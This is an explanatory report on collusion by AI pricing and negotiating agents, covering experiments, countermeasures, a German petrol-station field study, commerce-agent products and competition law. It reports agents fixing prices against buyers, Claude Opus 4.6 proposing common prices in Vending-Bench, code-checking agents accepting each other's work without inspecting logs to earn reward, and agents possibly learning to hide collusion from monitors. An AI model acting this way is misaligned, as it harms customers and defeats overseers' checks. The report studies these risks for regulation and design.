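By these formulas, two sellers at the monopoly price would each keep about 17 per period, less than the 22 they would earn by competing. At a price of 1.65, each would keep about 27, so a moderate overcharge would still have been more profitable than competing. The agents settled on prices well below 1.65, perhaps because they saw only that their profits shrank when prices had been high for a while. Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they suspected a regulator.

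The random seller drew a new price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period. Adding it lowers the competitive price by only about 0.08, but the agents' average price fell by 0.40 with the profit wording. A third seller doesn't always lower prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, three patient agents charged the full cartel price. The random seller may have been more effective because its price didn't respond to anything the agents did. The single-defector model by Collina and colleagues also suggests that one uncooperative seller can bring prices down. But somebody would have to run this third business and deliver the goods, and honest sellers might leave the market if prices stayed below the competitive level.

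Garra tests only one model, so the study can't show which countermeasures work across models. Its statistical tests cover only whether prices differ between the two wordings, not whether each countermeasure lowered them. Together with *Institutional AI*, the study suggests that penalties that reduce profit are more reliable than warnings. A warning lowered prices with DeepSeek-V3.1, but a similar text worsened GPT-5 Mini's collusion score.

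### Who imposes the penalty

Both penalty systems need a monitor that knows what prices would be under competition. The experimenters could calculate this from the demand formula, but a regulator of real mattress or soap prices has no such formula. If it sets the benchmark too low, it will fine honest sellers. Tran and Yu point out that a high price doesn't prove that anyone enforces it, so even with the right benchmark, a fine for high prices would also penalize sellers that had only misjudged demand.

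*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists further difficulties. It can be hard to tell which agent is responsible for a pattern that emerged from the behavior of several. Owners can easily copy or modify an agent, so a suspended one might come back under another name. Agents may also learn to avoid detection. Reid and colleagues propose that marketplaces watch for sellers whose prices move together and pause trading when they do. They also suggest logging agents' messages and written reasoning, but warn developers not to penalize agents during training for what the logs reveal, because this could teach them to collude in less visible ways. These proposals are untested, and a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale may not be a neutral monitor.

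### Clearing the agents' memory

Penalties may work less well once agents are used to colluding. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied this in a task where two agents check each other's code. The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log. The log never fits into the short messages the agents can exchange, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject everything. But accepting usually earns it 10 points, and pairs often begin to accept each other's work after seeing only a summary.

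Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs that had reached this point, 15 for each of three models, and continued each history with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents then accepted. In the last two rows, the reward had also stopped.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents are told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
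| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| All memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty cancelled the reward for accepting sound work, yet most pairs kept colluding. Deleting the chat stopped the collusion for one model, but only a complete wipe stopped it for all three. So if the soap suppliers' agents had agreed on a price in a shared channel, closing the channel and deleting the conversation might not stop them from keeping to that price. A complete wipe would also destroy what each agent had learned about its customers and costs.

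Replacing one agent had a lasting effect only when there was no reward. When the reward continued and the new agent ran on a different model, the pair colluded again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

These results may not carry over to pricing. Cahyono also tried two market games but couldn't use them, because even new agents didn't behave competitively in them. If agents overcharge from the start, as GPT-4 agents did in Fish and colleagues' experiments, they will overcharge again after their memory is wiped.

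### Changing the market or the agent

Other countermeasures change what agents see, whom they meet or how developers build them.

| Countermeasure | Tested on pricing agents? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide rivals' prices | Yes | Honest sellers adjust more slowly, and buyers find it harder to compare |
| Delay rivals' prices | No | Sellers react late to real changes in the market |
| Close message channels | Yes, with mixed results | Agents can't arrange legitimate business |
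| Use different models | Yes, with mixed results | Some firms can't use the model they prefer |
| Change rivals at random | Yes, mostly with Q-learning | Buyers and sellers lose lasting relationships |
| Train agents against competitive partners | No | Agents may become worse at cooperating |
| Have people approve price changes | No | Decisions take longer and need staff |

Hiding rivals' prices roughly halved the collusion index in one experiment by Bichler and colleagues. But honest sellers use the same information to compete. In the same researchers' simulations of older learning programs, the cheapest seller won every customer. When both programs used the rival's price to calculate what they would have earned at every other price, their prices reached the competitive level within 10,000 periods. Programs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000.

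Restricting information about prices and offers can also hurt buyers. A shop can hardly hide its posted prices from a rival's agent without also hiding them from customers. In a private negotiation, a ban on passing on offers would prevent the hotel's agent from using one supplier's offer to bargain for a better one from the other.

A delay might do less harm. Suppose the soap suppliers see each other's prices only after k months and can't tell from lost orders that the other has undercut them. A supplier that undercuts then earns 40 euros a month for k months before the price war starts, and holding firm pays only if

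δᵏ ≥ 1/2

If the sellers' monthly discount factor δ is 0.9, a delay of seven months makes undercutting profitable. If δ is 0.99, the delay must be 69 months, so a delay would do little to stop patient sellers from colluding. Reid and colleagues propose compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, but to prevent sudden crashes rather than collusion.

Sellers that can't see each other's prices may still charge too much if they keep meeting the same rival. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) tested this with Q-learning programs in two-seller markets. In half of the runs, each seller faced the same rival throughout. In the rest, the software re-paired four sellers at random about every 50 rounds. Keeping the same rival raised profits by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels (95% confidence interval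 20% to 35%). Profits were higher with a fixed rival in all 20 pairs of runs.

Final prices rose about as much when sellers couldn't see their rival's price and therefore couldn't punish a price cut. Arslan and colleagues suggest that two sellers that meet repeatedly learn from the same events, so when one tries a high price and both earn well, each comes to value the price it was charging. About half of the predictions they made from this explanation were correct.

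By the end of training, the effect of random pairing was no longer clear among sellers that could see each other's prices, so it may work best with hidden prices. The evidence for language models is weaker. Two Qwen2.5 models also charged more when they kept the same rival and couldn't see its price, but models from two other families didn't. A marketplace can change a seller's rivals only if it decides who competes for which order, so the method can't be used for two petrol stations on the same road. Marketplaces may not need to keep changing the rivals, though. In a follow-up with a simple Q-learner, having about three permanent rivals raised profits much less than having one.

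*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* proposes that policymakers encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithms, but using different language models may not be enough. In *Institutional AI*, pairs of different models had an average collusion score of 3.22 without rules, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model. Lee also found no consistent benefit from mixing models.

The evidence for training agents against competitive partners is indirect. Tran and Yu's small model learned to overcharge by training against a rival that copied its prices, so training against a rival that undercuts might teach it not to. Arslan and colleagues cite research on other games in which developers train agents with varied partners, because agents that always practise with the same partner often do badly with new ones. None of these studies trains a language-model seller this way and then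 measures its prices.

Some software vendors already offer systems in which a seller's agent prepares a price change and a person approves it, according to Bichler and colleagues. Reid and colleagues recommend human approval for large or irreversible deals, although it reduces speed and scale. It is unknown whether approval would lower prices. A manager at mattress manufacturer A who sees that customers still buy at 450 euros has no obvious reason to reject that price. Approval could even hurt customers if it delays price cuts as much as increases. Reid and colleagues argue that a marketplace has to make such controls compulsory for all sellers, because sellers benefit from collusion.

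### When agents should cooperate

A measure that makes agents less cooperative can do harm in settings where they need to cooperate. The agents in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma betrayed each other and so earned much less. Reid and colleagues describe a test in which language models shared a resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have sustained it. Training agents to outdo every rival might make this worse, and a firm might need those same agents to share a delivery fleet or a computing budget.

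Restricting communication can also backfire. In the code-checking task, agents couldn't follow the rules because their messages had to be short. When Cahyono removed the length limit and planted faulty work, the agents that had been colluding read the complete logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

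## Deployed systems and competition law

Researchers who study real markets can't calculate the competitive price, as experimenters can, and they often don't know which sellers use pricing software. The first large field study of such software was on German petrol stations, and the software was an older kind of program, not a language model.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how German petrol stations' margins changed after pricing software became widely available in 2017. According to its vendors, the software uses machine learning trained on past prices, sales and costs, and keeps adjusting as new data arrive. Most stations let it run without human intervention.

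Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, which gave the researchers detailed price records. But stations don't announce which software they use, so the researchers had to infer it from sudden changes in how a station priced. Clark and Ershov (2023), who worked on the study, explain the method in a summary that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers used four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. If at least two breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017.

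Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead, because a station with a better manager might both buy the software and earn more. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a head office that helps with the cost makes adoption more likely for reasons unrelated to the local market. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

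Stations without a local competitor did not gain from the software, and in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This pattern is the main reason to think that the software weakened competition, because software that only forecast demand better should help any station that uses it.

The size of the margin increase in those markets is less certain. Clark and Ershov put it at almost 40%. In a January 2021 working paper, Assad and colleagues reported 38% for markets with two stations, or 3.2 cents per litre, which implies an earlier margin of about 8.4 cents. Drivers there paid 4 cents more per litre, or 2 euros for a 50-litre tank. An early version by Assad gave 28%, MSI's (2024) announcement of a talk by Ershov gave 30%, and Reid and colleagues cite 36%. The abstract of the published article gives no percentage. The method also changed. The 2021 paper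 used three markers instead of four and counted about 30% of stations as adopters. "Roughly 30 to 40%" is therefore safer than any single figure, but all versions report that the increase required every local rival to adopt.

Where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price increase. In the 2021 paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it, which would fit software that gradually learns that undercutting is unprofitable.

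The researchers identified adopters partly by their faster response to competitors, so it is not surprising that adopters respond quickly, although this doesn't explain why they respond only to cuts. The evidence also doesn't come from a forced-deviation test, in which a station is made to cut its price. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software firms. They also don't know whether rival stations used the same software, which matters a good deal for the law.

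Much simpler programs may have a similar effect. Schwartz (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, points out that millions of online retailers can, with a few clicks, set up a program that copies competitors' prices, and argues that such "gullible" programs can collude by accident. Tran and Yu's small model learned to overcharge when its rival was a price-copying program of this kind. A language-model agent that enters an online market may therefore meet sellers that raise their prices when it does, even if no other seller uses a language model.

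### Language-model agents in shops

In September 2026, Anthropic released open-source code that a retailer can use to build one agent for its staff and another for its customers. Shopify and the travel site Priceline already run live agents on Anthropic's technology, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Commerce Agent Blueprint With Visa and Mastercard*.

The merchant agent, which store staff use, can recommend price changes. Anthropic's developer guide, *Commerce agent*, describes how the agent reads the store's sales, stock and pricing systems and then stages each change for review. Ordinary software checks the change against the store's limits, such as the largest permitted price move, when the agent stages it and again before it takes effect. A person must also approve the change outside the conversation, for example by pressing a button, and typing "yes" to the agent has no effect.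 commercetools' *Build a shopping agent with the Anthropic commerce-agents blueprint* describes the same approval step for stores on another company's platform.

The merchant agent bases its pricing advice on the store's own sales history, and Anthropic's guide doesn't mention a feed of rivals' prices. Bichler and colleagues' agents ended up near the competitive price with a similar interface. But a store could add rivals' prices to the data it connects, and the manager who approves the changes can look them up anyway. The limit on price moves could hinder either collusion or competition. With a 5% limit, the agent can't match a rival's 10% cut in one step, so it is slower both to punish the rival and to compete.

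The customers' agent works inside a single store's app. It searches the catalogue, answers questions and fills a cart, and the customer confirms the purchase. It takes prices from the store's records and doesn't haggle, so it never bargains with another agent over the gains from a sale. However, whom the agent represents isn't obvious, because the retailer builds it and the customer relies on it. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* reports that shoppers' carts are up to 35% larger with such agents. That is the company's own figure, and a larger cart could mean that customers found what they needed or bought more than they had planned.

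Customers can also use their own agents. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* lists shopping services inside chatbots, browsers that complete a checkout, and programs on the customer's device that visit shops' websites. These agents can compare posted prices across shops. Christopher Suarez, a lawyer quoted in PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Raises Alarm Bells for Antitrust Regulators*, said most of the agents he had seen still allow some human intervention, such as a diner approving a pizza order.

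Procurement agents are closer to the hotel's agent, which buys soap from the same suppliers every month. In *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, the law firm FBT Gibbons describes procurement agents trained on shared vendor data and pricing agents that read competitors' prices in real time as emerging products. Agents in Anthropic's Project Deal closed real deals without asking their owners, but that was a one-off experiment among colleagues.

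| Type of agent | Prices it sees | Who approves | Does it meet the same parties repeatedly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant agent in Anthropic's blueprint | The store's own, unless the store adds others | A member of staff | Only indirectly, if the store has the same rivals over time |
| Shopping agent in Anthropic's blueprint | One store's catalogue | The customer | Yes, the same store |
| Customer's own shopping agent | Posted prices in many stores | Usually the customer | Sometimes |
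| Procurement agent | Suppliers' offers, perhaps with shared vendor data | Depends on the firm | Probably, where the firm reorders |
| Pricing agent with a live feed | Rivals' current prices | Depends on the firm | Yes, if the rivals stay the same |

The pricing agent with a live feed comes closest to the conditions in Fish and colleagues' experiments, especially if nobody approves its prices. Putting a language model in charge of a store's catalogue doesn't by itself create those conditions.

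The nearest thing to a documented case of collusion by deployed language-model agents is still a test rather than a deployment. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by Andon Labs on Vending-Bench, an evaluation in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked." The collusion was explicit rather than tacit, because the model proposed the prices in messages. Arman Oruc, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, said in an interview that not much had happened yet with agents that make pricing decisions on their own. This limited activity is weak evidence of how they would behave in wider use, so experiments remain the main evidence on language models.

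### Why tacit collusion is usually legal

If the managers of the two soap suppliers agree to ask 100 euros and tell their agents to do so, they have fixed prices, and using software is no defence. Baer (2023), a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, told the Senate about two companies selling posters on Amazon that grew tired of competing and made an agreement. The department prosecuted them criminally.

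If each supplier only watches the other's prices and decides to stay at 100, the law usually permits it. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, covers only a "contract, combination … or conspiracy", which requires an agreement. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and also "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination between firms. The EU stated in a 2017 submission to the OECD that the article still lets producers consider their competitors' present and foreseeable conduct.

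Courts accept high prices of this kind partly to avoid discouraging independent competition. A supplier that sees its rival's price may undercut it or choose not to, and a ban on responding to rivals would prevent both. In a 2015 case about text-message prices, a US appeals court said that tacit collusion "probably shouldn't be" illegal. US courts generally look for evidence that the firms did not act independently, typically some form of open communication.

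Hovenkamp's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* quotes the economist Tibor Scitovsky's remark from 1941 that firms that learn from experience will sooner or later act as though they had combined. Software might change what investigators can prove, though. Clark and Ershov note that competition authorities have looked for communication because they can't observe the rule a manager uses to set prices. A program's rule is in its code, so an authority could ban particular rules or test a program in simulated markets before a firm uses it.

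That is easier with the simple programs Schwartz describes than with a language model. A program that matches the lowest competing price follows a rule that anyone can read, while a language model's response to a price cut depends on its training, prompt, notes and the data it sees. An authority would therefore have to test the whole system. Bichler and colleagues likewise conclude that audits need to cover deployment decisions as well as the prompt and the model. They avoid the word "collusion" for their own results because of its meaning in competition law.

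### Shared pricing software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and eight states sued the company and several large landlords, alleging that the software helped the landlords coordinate and inflate rents. The department agreed to settle its claims against RealPage in November 2025.

Unlike two soap suppliers whose agents watch each other, the landlords gave private data to one company, RealPage. Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI Agreements Beyond Price Fixing* describes the government's theory that each landlord that shares its data understands that the others do the same and that all of them benefit. Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke, with RealPage as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. The agreement lies in the exchange of data, so the landlords don't need to discuss rents with each other.

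According to FBT Gibbons, the settlement bars RealPage from giving identical recommendations to different owners in the same market. Its software must also let recommendations fall below past minimums as readily as they rise above past maximums. Several landlords have agreed to stop using products that rely on rivals' private data. These settlements don't establish how a court would have ruled on the theory at trial.

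Oruc raises some objections to this theory. In most such cases nobody has alleged that competitors phoned each other, or that a firm would use the software only if its rivals did too. Many firms will buy a good product, and he thinks it would be a problem if that innocent choice got them into legal trouble.

If two suppliers rent the same language model and each gives its agent only its own data, they may arrive at the same price because copies of the model respond similarly, but neither supplier has learned anything private about the other. If a vendor instead pools both suppliers' sales records to improve one pricing agent, the arrangement looks much more like RealPage. Tian's optimiser, which tuned one prompt to raise two sellers' combined profit, would be even closer to RealPage. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) likewise distinguishes single-firm use of algorithms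 from hub-and-spoke arrangements, and public data from private data.

New state and city laws also mostly deal with shared tools. California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to SCOCAblog's *The Limits of Competition Regulation in an AI Driven Market*, the law targets collusion through shared pricing tools but leaves a gap where firms appear to make decisions independently. It would probably not cover two suppliers whose separate agents only read each other's posted prices. Seattle and San Francisco have banned algorithmic pricing tools in housing, and New York has passed a similar law, which faces a legal challenge. These housing laws would not protect businesses buying supplies, such as a hotel buying soap.

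Much of what authorities have said concerns pricing software in general, not language-model agents. In 2017, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said one of the biggest future challenges for enforcement was the risk that automated systems could make cartels more effective. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that stronger evidence might justify making firms prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement. It also considered extending liability to the companies that supply the expertise. The US Justice Department's position in RealPage shows how it treats shared data, but doesn't settle what it would do about separate agents.

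In March, MLex (2026) reported on a panel discussion where Adam Cella called it "a sticky situation" for the definition of an agreement when separate algorithms learn to collude and talk to each other. If one agent sends another a proposed price, the case looks like ordinary price-fixing, except that it may happen without any employee knowing.

### Too little liability or too much

Clark and Ershov think a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break most countries' competition laws, even if rivals' software then keeps prices high. On this view, the law does not cover the problem found in the experiments. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes to close this gap by certifying agents before they make market decisions.

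The same paper discusses two objections. The first is that collusion in experiments results from simplified markets. The German study partly answers this because it found higher margins in a real market, though with different software. The second is that managers may lawfully respond to rivals' prices, so a ban for agents would hold machines to a stricter standard than people. The paper's answer is that treating agents like human executives is a category error. A more practical reason for a different standard is that an authority can copy an agent and test how it reacts to a price cut, which it can't do with a manager.

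Others worry that firms could face liability for something they never intended. A columnist in Mint, who had predicted nine years earlier that the law would be poorly suited to colluding algorithms, now argues that it "may reach too far". Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at Linklaters, warn that a company can't avoid liability just because an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to ask whether the company could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome.

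In a reply to a reader, Hovenkamp takes a similar view of agents that communicate. He thinks the human operator has a duty to prevent foreseeable collusion and should be liable for failing to. He leaves open whether courts should treat such collusion as automatically illegal or weigh its effects case by case.

Foreseeability is a promising test for agents with a private channel, because several experiments have shown that sellers' agents use such channels to fix prices. It works less well for agents that see only prices, because a firm that has read Fish and colleagues' study could foresee a high price but not whether it would come from collusion or a misreading of demand.

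The two worries are compatible. One firm could escape liability when its agent quietly matches a rival's price, while another faces legal trouble for buying popular software that its competitors also use. Chen would rely less on concepts of conduct and intent that suit people. She proposes that regulators consider how firmly a system commits to a strategy, what data it uses and whether a third party supplies it to competitors, and then regulate data use and design directly. For the soap suppliers, that could mean a rule about which of a rival's prices their agents may see, even if no one can prove an agreement.

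### Bargaining without a public record

The German researchers could compare thousands of stations because the law required the stations to report their prices, but private negotiations offer no such data. According to an article abstract on PYMNTS, private bargaining between agents creates a new problem for enforcement. Agencies can audit the public prices set by sellers' software, but agents haggling over, say, the last seat on a flight could reach cartel-like outcomes in exchanges that nobody records and people might not understand.

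The lack of a public price is a real difficulty, but system designers can choose to keep a record of the negotiation. Language-model agents usually exchange text, which their software can store more easily than a hotel can record what its purchasing manager said on the phone. A record of the final price alone wouldn't be enough to identify collusion. An airline with one seat left can charge a lot simply because the seat is scarce, even if it competes hard on every other flight.

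To investigate the soap suppliers, an authority would want every offer, including the rejected ones, with a record of when it was made and what information the agent had then. The authority could then check whether one supplier changed its offers after learning about the other's. With each agent's model version, prompt and notes, it could also rerun the negotiation with one offer changed. The hotel's records would contain only part of this, because the hotel doesn't know what the suppliers' agents saw.

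Publishing all these records could make collusion easier. Clark and Ershov point out that Germany's disclosure rules gave pricing software both data to learn from and a perfect view of rivals' prices. If the soap suppliers could read each other's private offers, they would spot a secret discount at once, making it easier to keep the price high. A marketplace could avoid this by keeping the records confidential and giving them only to an authority.
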